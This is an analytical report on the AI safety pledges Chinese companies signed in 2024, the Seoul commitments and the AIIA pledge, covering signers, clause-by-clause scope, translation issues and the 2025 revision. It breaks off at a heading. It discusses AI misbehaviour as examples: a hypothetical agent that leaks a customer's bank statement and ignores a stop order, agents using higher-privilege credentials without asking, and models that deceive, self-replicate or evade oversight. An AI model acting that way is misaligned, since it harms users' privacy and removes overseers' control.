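# The safety commitments Chinese AI companies signed in 2024: Zhipu's Seoul signature and the AI Industry Alliance pledge

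## The two documents and who signed them

In 2024 Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) companies signed two sets of safety promises, one international and one domestic. The British and South Korean governments announced the international set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"), at a summit in Seoul in May. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, published the domestic set, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺, the "Alliance commitments"), in December with the signatures of seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek. Neither document is a law, but a company that signs either one promises to assess the risks of its AI models, test them for dangerous or unreliable behaviour, protect its systems against intruders and tell the public something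 about how it does this.

The Seoul text grew out of a series of international meetings on the risks of advanced AI. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China despite some opposition. China, the United States, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries signed a declaration that recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and loosely committed them to keep talking. At the next summit, six months later, the hosts sought commitments from the companies that build the models.

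### The Seoul commitments

The hosts published the text on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. According to a UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the two governments secured the agreement of sixteen companies. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, and Zhipu from China.

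The document itself, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), opens with a general undertaking to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly. It also contains the one promise with a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework, a document on how it handles severe risks, by the following summit, which France held in February 2025. A list of eight current best practices comes next:

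- testing models by attacking them (red-teaming), with both staff and outsiders;
- working toward sharing information;
- guarding unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that make a model what it is, against hackers and disloyal insiders;
- encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws;
- helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- reporting publicly what a model can do, where it fails and what it is suitable for;
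- giving priority to research on risks to society;
- building AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.

The main body has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three "outcomes". Outcome 1, on identifying and managing risk, takes up paragraphs I to V. Here the companies promise to set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to say what they will do when a model reaches one. Outcome 2 (paragraph VI) covers accountability inside the company, and Outcome 3 (paragraphs VII and VIII) covers openness to outsiders. Both mostly refer back to the risk assessment and thresholds in Outcome 1.

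The Seoul commitments cover only "frontier AI", defined at the end of the text as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. On a strict reading, a company whose best model trails the leading ones has not yet promised anything about that model. This limit matters more for a Chinese start-up than for OpenAI or Google. The text does not specify who decides which models qualify.

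Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in May 2024. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he cautions against reading the other companies' absence as a lack of interest.

Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, develops large language models called GLM. The company now also goes by Z.ai. Its backers include Alibaba companies, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi. In early 2025 Singer ranked it third by market share among Chinese companies that supply language models to businesses. In a statement for the British press release, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, called safety a "crucial responsibility" on the way to artificial general intelligence. He mentioned the Seoul signature again the next month at a large AI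 conference in Beijing.

Two more Chinese companies have since joined Zhipu in signing the Seoul commitments. The UK government's web page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update on 7 February 2025 that added further organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the four new names the same day: the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI, the American chip designer Nvidia, and Magic, a Californian company that works on automated coding. MiniMax makes language models and chatbots that play characters. 01.AI, founded by the former Google and Microsoft executive Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) places the two Chinese signatures "on the sidelines" of the Paris summit, but the British page listed them three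 days before the summit opened. Three of the twenty companies on the Seoul list are therefore Chinese. A Chinese count from September 2025 also gives twenty, so neither DeepSeek, Alibaba nor any other large Chinese developer had been added by then.

### The Alliance commitments

The count comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT says in its 2026 research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that it also drafted the Alliance commitments and released them through AIIA in December 2024.

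The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) are best dated to 24 December. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that follows Chinese AI safety closely, links that date to the companies' endorsement. AGORA, an American database of AI policy documents, reproduces the commitments under the date of 1 December, which looks like a placeholder entered by someone who knew only the month.

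AIIA and CAICT are closely linked. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) describes AIIA as led by CAICT and cites a 2021 count of more than 500 members, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. CAICT provides the secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is AIIA's secretary-general. CAICT also has a testing business, which by March 2024 had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell. CAICT had therefore already worked with several of the companies that signed the promises it drafted.

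The Alliance text is simpler in form than the Seoul one. It consists of a preamble, six commitments of a few sentences each, and the list of signers. The preamble presents the promises as industry self-regulation in the service of "high-quality development", a stock phrase of Chinese economic policy. Commitment I covers safety teams and risk management; II, model testing; III, data security; IV, the security of the hardware and software on which AI systems run; V, transparency; and VI, research on newer risks such as those of AI agents and robots. The text does not define frontier AI or limit its scope to the most advanced models. Commitment II singles out large models for extra attention, but the rest of the text applies to any AI a signer develops or deploys.

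Singer finds similar promises and sometimes identical language in the two documents, and concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. Both include red-teaming and public statements of a model's capabilities and limitations, and both end with a promise to use AI to address society's problems, so his conclusion is easy to accept. He also thinks Chinese policymakers prefer to give an international idea domestic roots before they adopt it. For example, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before it signed the Bletchley declaration. The Alliance text has no close equivalent to the Seoul thresholds and instead has each company set a "realistic" risk baseline for itself. It also adds a clause on safety measures for open-source releases, which the Seoul text lacks.

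### The seventeen first signers

The English version of the list gives legal names, several of them translated word for word from the Chinese. DeepSeek, whose Chinese name means roughly "deep seeking", appears as "DeepQuest".

| Name in the English list (shortened) | Familiar name | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (China) | Alibaba | E-commerce, cloud computing, Qwen models |
| Beijing Baidu Network Technology | Baidu | Search, Ernie models |
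| Beijing Volcano Engine Technology | Volcano Engine | Cloud arm of ByteDance, which created TikTok |
| Beijing Megvii Technology | Megvii | Image recognition |
| Beijing Zero One Everything Technology | 01.AI | Language models |
| Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research | DeepSeek | Language models with published weights |
| Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Language models |
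| Fourth Paradigm (Beijing) Technology | 4Paradigm | AI software for businesses |
| Huawei Technologies | Huawei | Telecoms equipment, chips, Pangu models |
| iFlytek | iFlytek | Speech technology |
| Ant Technology Group | Ant Group | Payments (Alipay) |
| 360 Security Technology | Qihoo 360 | Cybersecurity |
| Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology | SenseTime | Image recognition |
| Shanghai Xiyu Technology | MiniMax | Language models, character chatbots |
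| Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems | Tencent | WeChat, games, Hunyuan models |
| China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology | China Telecom | AI subsidiary of a state telecoms operator |
| China Mobile Communications Group | China Mobile | State telecoms operator |

Anyone checking whether a company has kept its word needs to know which legal entity signed. ByteDance's only signatory is Volcano Engine, its cloud services subsidiary, so on a literal reading the parent company has not signed. China Telecom also signed through a subsidiary, while the China Mobile group itself signed.

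All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list are in the table. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments first, while MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Alliance commitments in December and the Seoul commitments the following February. The other fourteen companies, including DeepSeek, have signed only the Alliance commitments. DeepSeek signed about a month before its R1 model made it famous abroad.

Some well-known developers were not among the first seventeen signers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024, recounts a discussion of AI safety that June among the heads of the Chinese start-ups Baichuan, ModelBest, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. The head of Baichuan compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and the head of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, raised the possibility of a model with intentions of its own. Of the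 four companies, only Zhipu was in the first group of signers. By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signers.

### The 2025 framework and the body behind it

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partner institutions released a revised version with seven commitments. This 2025 framework, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), repeats most of the 2024 text and adds material on international cooperation and the misuse of AI in high-risk fields.

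The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, but it resembles them only partly. The British institute is a government body that tests models, with more than 100 staff and a budget of £50 million a year. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, and its work so far has been to speak for China abroad. Concordia AI lists eight founding members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT, and another think tank close to the industry ministry. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) found in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA had no dedicated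 staff or budget of its own, although an official of China's main economic planning agency had publicly confirmed that the government backs it.

No AI company is among the founding members, so the standing of the 2025 framework is unclear. The published text names CnAISDA's members as its initiators and doesn't list any company signatures. Elmgren and colleagues describe a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. In its announcement, CAICT mentions working with the companies that have signed to implement the framework, but these could be the companies that signed in 2024. Until someone publishes a list, it is safest to assume that a company is bound, if at all, by the Alliance commitments it signed in 2024.

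### One Chinese word for safety and security

The English title changed from "Safety Commitments" in 2024 to "Security and Safety Commitments Framework" in 2025. The Chinese title used the same word both years, 安全 (*ānquán*), which covers both English terms. In English discussions of AI, "safety" usually means that a system does no harm through its own behaviour or through what its users do with it, and "security" means that outsiders cannot steal it, break into it or tamper with it. A Chinese reader can tell which is meant only from context, if at all. The new English title therefore does not show that the commitments became broader.

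Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" each time 安全 occurs, and they have not chosen consistently. In Commitment I, 安全团队 is "safety teams" in the 2024 English version and "security and safety teams" in the 2025 one. Under the Chinese wording, a company could claim that its long-established cybersecurity department is the required team, whereas an English reader of the 2024 version would expect people who study how models behave.

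The word also has a political meaning. Elmgren and Guest cite the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who observes that Communist Party calls for "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI have historically referred mainly to national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. This usage may be changing. When the party leadership called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI 安全, the official English translation used "safety", while translations of some earlier documents used "security".

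### What "voluntary" means

Signing either document was voluntary. The Seoul text uses that word, and the Alliance preamble uses the terms self-regulation and self-discipline (自律), to much the same effect. Neither document sets a penalty for breaking a promise or appoints anyone to decide whether a signer has done so. The Seoul text also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, if they explain the change publicly. Even supporters treated the promises as a first step. In the British press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said that regulation would have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for domestic law.

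Chinese companies also face binding rules. Under a regulation of July 2023, anyone who offers a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public must register it with the authorities, test it against a bank of questions and give regulators access before launch. Concordia AI reports that 302 systems had gone through this process by the end of 2024. The tests concentrate on forbidden political content, discrimination and commercial violations. They do little about the severe risks at the centre of the Seoul text, so managing those risks depends more on the voluntary promises.

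A voluntary pledge backed by a ministry's institute may also put more pressure on companies than the word "voluntary" suggests. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an industry self-discipline pledge, and Singer traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to that work. A company that signs an AIIA pledge therefore has reason to suspect that some of it will become law. After the 2024 signing, CAICT also asked the signers to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests.

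## What the promises require of an AI system's behaviour

A safety promise can concern the company or the system it builds. A company that promises to test its model before release fulfils that promise by testing, whatever the results, but if it promises that the model will not reveal customers' files, any leak by the model breaks the promise, however careful the staff were. The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published and the China AI Industry Alliance's pledge both consist mostly of promises about the company, plus some promises to inform outsiders.

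The table sorts the clauses by what they govern. A clause with several duties appears in several columns. "Practice" refers to the eight best practices near the start of the Seoul text.

| Clause | Company procedures | System behaviour | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, opening | Develop and deploy responsibly | | Publish a safety framework; explain later changes |
| Seoul, practice 1 | Red-team models | | |
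| Seoul, practice 2 | | | Work toward sharing information |
| Seoul, practice 3 | Protect unreleased weights | | |
| Seoul, practice 4 | Encourage outsiders to report flaws | | |
| Seoul, practice 5 | | Let users recognise AI-generated sound and images | |
| Seoul, practice 6 | | | Report capabilities, limits and suitable uses |
| Seoul, practice 7 | Give priority to research on societal risks | | |
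| Seoul, practice 8 | Build AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges | | |
| Seoul I | Assess risks throughout a model's life | | |
| Seoul II | Set thresholds and watch for breaches | | Explain how the company chose them |
| Seoul III | Plan how to choose and apply mitigations | "Modifying system behaviours", as an example | |
| Seoul IV | Follow set steps at a threshold; in the extreme, stop | | |
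| Seoul V | Invest in better methods | | |
| Seoul VI | Assign roles and resources | | |
| Seoul VII | | | Report on I–VI to the public, and in more detail to trusted actors |
| Seoul VIII | | | Explain what part outsiders play |
| Alliance, preamble | Accept oversight and keep improving | Keep the use of AI "people-centered" and "for good" | |
| Alliance I | Appoint a leader and teams; set risk baselines; manage risks | | |
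| Alliance II | Test models before release or update | Reliability, as a subject of tests | |
| Alliance III | Protect training and operational data | Prevent "unauthorized outputs" | |
| Alliance IV | Protect hardware and software; prepare for incidents | | |
| Alliance V | | | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks |
| Alliance VI | Study the risks of agents and robots; build "AI for good" | "Uncontrollable elements", as a subject of research | Share findings |

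Of these 24 clauses, 18 contain a duty about procedures, eight contain a duty to disclose, and six touch on the system's behaviour. Only two of those six, the ones on AI-generated media and unauthorised output, plainly require something an outsider could observe in the system itself.

### Mitigations and labels in the Seoul text

In paragraph III, companies promise to explain how they will choose and apply measures that keep severe risks within their thresholds. The paragraph gives two examples of such measures, "modifying system behaviours" and guarding unreleased weights. A developer worried that its model could help someone make a nerve agent could, under paragraph III, train the model to refuse questions about making one, or leave the model unchanged and restrict who can use it.

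The commitments can still require certain behaviour indirectly. Under paragraph IV, a company may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk will stay below the threshold. If training the model to refuse is the only way to achieve this, the company must either do the training or not proceed. Even then, what the model has to refuse depends on a threshold the company set itself.

The promise about AI-generated media is more direct, and anyone can check it by generating a picture and looking for the label. But it covers only "audio or visual content", so a chatbot that poses as a human clerk in writing does not breach it. The label need not come from the model either, since a hidden watermark with a public detection tool would probably count as a "mechanism". The clause now adds little to the existing obligations of a Beijing company such as Zhipu. In October 2026 the state newspaper Science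 and Technology Daily (科技日报) reported that the city's internet regulator was enforcing both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content.

### Reliability and control in the Alliance text

Commitment II comes closest to a general standard of good performance. Signers promise to test large models for safety and reliability in understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The stated purpose is to "enhance" performance, safety and reliability, so a company that found its medical model getting doses wrong and released it unchanged would defeat that purpose. But Commitment II sets no error rate or pass mark, so almost any improvement would satisfy it. Testing for reliability also differs from testing for honesty, because a test that counts wrong answers does not distinguish mistakes from deception.

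In Commitment VI, the signers promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in robots and in agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. This is a promise to do research, so a company that discovered its agent sometimes ignored instructions, and published the finding, would have kept it in full. The text does not define "uncontrollable elements", and the 2025 framework drops the phrase.

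An earlier AIIA draft pledge used stronger language. New America's *Translation* (2019), which introduced the draft to English readers, drew attention to the phrase "secure/safe and controllable" (安全可控). The draft held that AI should be controllable, whereas the 2024 signers promised only to study a lack of control over AI.

### What a model may not output

The clearest rule about behaviour in either document is the last sentence of the English version of Commitment III: "Prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models, thereby safeguarding data security and privacy rights." Read alone, it could cover any output the company did not want, including instructions for making a bomb.

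The Chinese wording is narrower. In CAICT's bilingual edition of the 2025 framework, which keeps this commitment almost unchanged, the rule appears in a sentence about three kinds of data: business secrets, users' private information, and "knowledge bases" (知识库) that users have uploaded. A knowledge base is a collection of documents that a model consults to answer questions. The 2024 English version uses "database" instead. Companies are to ensure that people can access these data only with authorisation, and that models do not "illegally output" them (非法输出). These kinds of data do not include a bomb recipe from the public internet.

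The choice between "illegally" and "unauthorized" matters in borderline cases. If a model shows one customer another's list of favourite restaurants, nobody has authorised the disclosure, but a lawyer might dispute whether it broke a law. If an employee uploads a former employer's secret designs and permits the model to share them, the output has the uploader's permission but may still be illegal. The English translator's choice of "unauthorized" is defensible, because Chinese engineers often use 非法 for access that a system's owner has not permitted, and the same sentence mentions authorisation just before. A signer could still insist on the literal meaning to defend itself.

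It is also unclear how strict the promise is. "Ensure" (确保) suggests that a single leak is a breach. But the commitment's heading is about taking measures to protect data, so a company with sound encryption and access controls could say it kept the promise despite a leak. The first reading suits the sentence better, because the signers could have promised "reasonable efforts" and did not. 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026) reports that 31 companies, including Tencent and Baidu, signed a convention in July 2026 on personal data handled by agents. This later pledge again relies on procedures. As a CAICT engineer explained it, the convention requires the companies to control risks at each stage of collecting, storing and processing data.

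### "People-centered" and "AI for good"

The Alliance preamble ends with a promise to ensure that the application of AI "always remains people-centered and aligned with the principle of AI for good". This sounds like the broadest rule about behaviour in either text, but the Chinese wording of the 2025 framework is weaker. It uses the verb 促进 ("promote") and has no equivalent of "always", so a company that promotes the goal but falls short of it has not broken its promise.

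It is hard to say what would breach these promises. A signer that built a tool for defrauding pensioners would clearly breach them, but it would also break criminal law. In less extreme cases, the phrases give little guidance. A face recognition company could call its product people-centered because it finds missing children, and a critic could dispute that because it also tracks everyone else. Neither phrase specifies whose interests count, or how to weigh a user's wishes against those of the public or the state.

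Both are stock phrases of Chinese AI policy. A December 2024 CAICT report on AI risk governance lists "people-centered" (以人为本) with sovereign equality and a focus on development among the principles that China promotes abroad. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee, also takes a people-centered approach. The phrases add nothing that a tester could measure, but they may help a reader interpret an unclear clause elsewhere in the text, and critics can quote them back at a company.

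A regulation that took effect on 15 July 2026 sets testable requirements for AI services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. According to 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), providers may not foster emotional dependence or manipulate users' feelings to push them into unreasonable decisions. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they must recognise and respond to extreme distress. An inspector can check compliance by posing as a lonely teenager and observing how the chatbot responds. Two large services, Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, announced that they would close their features for custom AI characters on the day the regulation took effect.

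### Honesty, obedience, shutdown and refusal

Neither document requires a system to tell the truth, to follow its operator's instructions, to accept being switched off, or to refuse any particular request. The Seoul clause on AI-generated media requires honesty only about the origin of sounds and images. A Seoul signer could set a threshold for deception or loss of control, but it is not required to. The Alliance text does not set an order of priority among instructions from the developer, the business that deploys the system, and the user.

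The promises include no rules on what a model must refuse. Singer mentions that an early DeepSeek model reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. If a signer's model did the same today, the English phrase "unauthorized outputs" might just cover it, but the Chinese sentence would not. To establish a breach, a critic would have to show that the company had failed to test the model or manage the risk.

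Ideas for such rules were already circulating in China. Concordia AI reports that Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line at Davos in January 2024. In March, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on five red lines for AI, most of which concern what a system does: autonomous replication, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. The companies made both sets of promises later and did not adopt the list in either.

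### Should the promises have covered behaviour?

There is good reason to bind companies to procedures. Law-making is slow, as CAICT points out in the same report, and attention had already moved to agents and robots while the rules for language models were still new. A duty to assess and test also applies to the next kind of system, whereas a rule written for chatbots may not. CAICT also observes that even experts struggle to explain how a deep learning model reaches its results, and that removing every risk is technically impossible. A company that guaranteed its model would never deceive anyone could not know that the guarantee was true. Downstream developers may also alter a model after release, and the original company cannot answer for all their changes.

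How a system should behave also depends on the circumstances. A model that refuses every question about poisons cannot help a toxicologist with their work, and an agent that halts whenever anyone tells it to is easy to sabotage.

American companies took much the same approach in September 2026, when they signed an accord at the White House. According to China National Radio, the accord has four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team to run it, independent outside review, and a board committee. The monitoring does concern behaviour, since the accord says it is meant to stop models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.

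The argument against relying on procedures is that a company can follow all of them and still release a system that lies to its users. Procedures are also hard for outsiders to see. Elmgren and colleagues could report in 2025 that no Chinese signer had fulfilled the Seoul commitments because the text includes a duty to publish, and a missing document is easy to notice. But mostly only people inside a company know whether its safety team does any serious work. Behaviour is often easier to check, because a tester with access to the product can order an agent to stop and see whether it does.

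The objection about circumstances is strong against broad rules such as "be honest" but much weaker against narrow ones. A promise that an agent will stop when told to by its authorised operator would accommodate the toxicologist but not the saboteur. The companies could have added a few such promises while keeping all the procedures, and the clause on unauthorised output shows that they were willing to make at least one.

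### A leaked file and an ignored command

Suppose a company that has signed both documents runs a customer-service agent for its own online shop. A customer uploads a bank statement to support a claim for a refund. The next day the agent quotes the statement to a stranger. A supervisor orders the agent to stop, but it keeps issuing refunds for another hour.

The leak breaches Commitment III of the Alliance text under both translations, because a bank statement is private information, the customer did not agree to its release, and the output is probably illegal too. The case would be weaker if the file were a photograph of a broken kettle, which is neither a business secret nor obviously private, and a single picture doesn't really count as a "knowledge base". If an independent shop ran the agent on a signer's model, the shop would have promised nothing, and the signer could blame how the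 shop had set up the system.

The leak does not breach any specific clause of the Seoul text, which has no rule on customer data. The text's thresholds are for severe risks from frontier models, and the leak of one bank statement is far less serious.

The ignored command does not in itself breach either document. A critic would have to point to an earlier failure by the company. If the company never tested the agent before release, it broke Commitment II, and if it never studied loss of control in agents, it arguably broke Commitment VI. Commitment IV requires an emergency procedure, but only for security incidents in infrastructure, so it may not cover an agent that misbehaves on servers that are working normally. Under the Seoul text, the company would be at fault only if the model counted as frontier AI and the company had, for example, skipped the risk assessment or deployed the model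 even though its risks exceeded the company's own threshold.

The July 2026 regulation would not help either. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told 科技日报 that it does not cover customer-service agents because they do not form lasting emotional bonds with users. Chinese authorities recognise a closely related danger. 东方财富网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) describes a warning that the China Academy of Industrial Internet issued on 6 November 2026 about agents that find and use higher-privilege credentials to continue a task without asking the user. On the same day, the industry ministry published a notice that brings agents preinstalled on phones and similar devices under its licensing rules, but those rules would not cover an agent on a shop's website.

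The industry's newest pledge deals with agents directly. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) lists the eight measures in this convention, which CAICT, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and others published on 4 November 2026. The measures include better security, governance and protection of users' rights, but none of the eight headings mentions stopping an agent.

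## Which harms the promises name and which they leave out

Both documents commit companies mainly to procedures, so their effect depends heavily on which harms the companies look for. A team that tests a model only for wrong answers and data leaks has kept a general promise to test it, but it won't have learned whether the model can help someone make nerve gas. Skipping that test is a breach if the promise mentions nerve gas, but if the promise names no particular harm, outsiders may object to the choice even though the company has broken no commitment.

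### The harms in the Alliance text

The pledge from the China AI Industry Alliance opens with a reference to "unpredictable risks" and becomes more specific in the commitments that follow:

- data poisoning, in which someone slips false or malicious material into the data that a model learns from (Commitment III);
- leaks of business secrets, private information and material that users have uploaded (Commitment III);
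- security vulnerabilities in the hardware and software on which AI systems run (Commitment IV);
- bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as agents and robots (Commitment VI).

Commitment II adds a further harm by implication, since it asks for reliability tests in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.

In most of these cases the victim is the AI company or its customer. An intruder corrupts the company's data, breaks into its servers or reads a customer's files. Under Commitment IV, companies attack their own infrastructure to find weak points, but the commitment does not cover a customer who uses the model to attack someone else's systems. Commitment VI extends to bias and loss of control, but it only commits companies to research.

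The pledge does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that AI carries out or assists, models that deceive people, or political content. It also omits fraud, disinformation and emotional dependence on chatbots, although CAICT, which drafted the pledge, treats the last two as serious in its 2026 report. There, CAICT cites an American couple's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their sixteen-year-old son to kill himself, and reports that Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI content in 2024.

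A signer still has some duty to consider harms the text omits. Commitment I calls for a process to identify risks, and a critic could argue that any serious process for a large language model would cover weapons. The company could reply that it sets its own risk baseline and that the text lists medicine and law, not pathogens, as areas for testing.

### "Severe risks" in the Seoul text

The text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments is even vaguer. It refers to "severe risks", "severe and novel threats" and "societal risks" without giving examples. The only concrete dangers it names are in its list of best practices, such as the theft of model weights. It lists no weapons and does not mention cyberattacks. Each company decides which risks are severe and gives its own examples of intolerable situations.

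That freedom is limited because the thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". China is a party to both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so Zhipu would find it hard to reconcile this phrase with a safety framework that ignored both kinds of weapon. But the conventions bind states and date from long before language models, so a company could dispute what "align" requires of it. No such treaty covers deception by AI models.

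The drafters had a more specific text to hand. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which American companies accepted in 2023, consist of eight items, and the eight best practices in the Seoul text follow them in the same order and often in the same words. Most of the named harms disappeared along the way:

| Subject | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Misuse, societal risks and national security, "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas" | "Severe and novel threats" |
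| Public reports | Include effects on fairness and bias | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses only |
| Research on societal risks | Includes bias, discrimination and privacy | No examples |

The White House text also lists what red-teamers should look for. They are to give significant attention to whether a model makes it easier to develop or obtain biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it helps people find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They must also consider the effects of the model using tools or controlling physical systems, whether it can copy itself, and whether it discriminates. These duties apply only "where relevant", and only to models more powerful than the company's best existing one. The list omits nuclear weapons and deception. Still, an outsider can ask a company that signed the 2023 White House text for its biological tests and treat the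 lack of an answer as a sign of breach. With a Seoul signer, the outsider would first have to argue that biological risks count as severe.

Governments filled part of this gap the day after the companies signed. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes a ministerial statement that 27 countries and the European Union agreed on 22 May 2024. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised a danger in models that evade human oversight through manipulation and deception or by replicating and adapting on their own.

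China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement. An American or South Korean company can use a statement its own government signed to define "severe", but Zhipu cannot. A critic who cites the statement against Zhipu is citing the opinion of other governments.

### The revision of July 2025

The 2025 CnAISDA framework keeps most of the Alliance text unchanged. The table summarizes the framework's seven commitments and compares their English wording with the December 2024 version.

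| 2025 commitment | What companies are to do | Change since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Name a leader and set up teams; set realistic risk baselines; take suitable measures for open-source releases; manage risks throughout development and deployment | "Security" now stands beside "safety" |
| II | Red-team models before release or update; test large models for safety and reliability, including in five named sectors | None of substance |
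| III | Detect and deal with data poisoning; encrypt operational data and control access to it; prevent unauthorised outputs | "Knowledge base" replaces "database" |
| IV | Monitor hardware and software; run penetration tests; prepare for security incidents | None of substance |
| V | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, suitable fields, limitations and risks | None of substance |
| VI | Research frontier safety; build AI for good and publish findings; assess and prevent misuse | Misuse replaces bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements |
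| VII | Join international exchanges; share experience of managing risks; educate the public and help close the "intelligence divide" | New |

The preamble differs slightly between its two languages. The English version describes self-discipline as a foundation for the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese version refers to the trust of society (社会信任), which could just as well mean the public at home.

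The important change in the harms named is in Commitment VI. In December 2024 the signers promised to assess risks in new applications, "including potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied intelligence (robots and other AI systems with a physical body). The July 2025 version omits that sentence. Under its last sentence, companies should instead assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and "prevent potential risks of their abuse in high-risk scenarios" (防范其在高危场景的潜在滥用风险).

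Translation does not explain the difference. The 2025 Chinese text contains no words for bias, discrimination, agents, robots or loss of control, and the translator of the 2024 pledge is unlikely to have invented all of them.

The revision added misuse to the Chinese promises for the first time. It also used a stronger verb, 防范 ("guard against"), where the 2024 signers had promised only to assess. But it dropped the text's only references to discrimination and to systems that escape control. It also dropped agents and robots, in a year when companies were deploying many more of them.

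The new clause's added scope depends on what counts as a high-risk scenario, and Chinese usage does not settle that. In its January 2026 report, CAICT applies the adjective 高危 ("high-risk") to chemistry and biology in discussing tests for hidden capabilities, but it also uses the exact phrase 高危场景 ("high-risk scenario") for coal mines with difficult geology and for the real-time management of power grids. A signer could therefore claim to have kept the promise by studying how someone might misuse its model to sabotage a mine, without examining risks involving pathogens.

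In the announcement it published with the CnAISDA text, CAICT said the revision added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier AI risks. This summary is accurate about the additions but generous, because CAICT did not mention what the revision removed. In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for AI models. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the benchmark's "frontier safety" part covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. By that definition, the 2025 revision added one frontier risk and deleted another.

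The deletion also contrasted with the concerns raised at the Shanghai conference where CAICT presented the framework. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned of losing control of self-improving AI. At a meeting on the sidelines, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement calling for red lines.

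### What Chinese state-linked documents list

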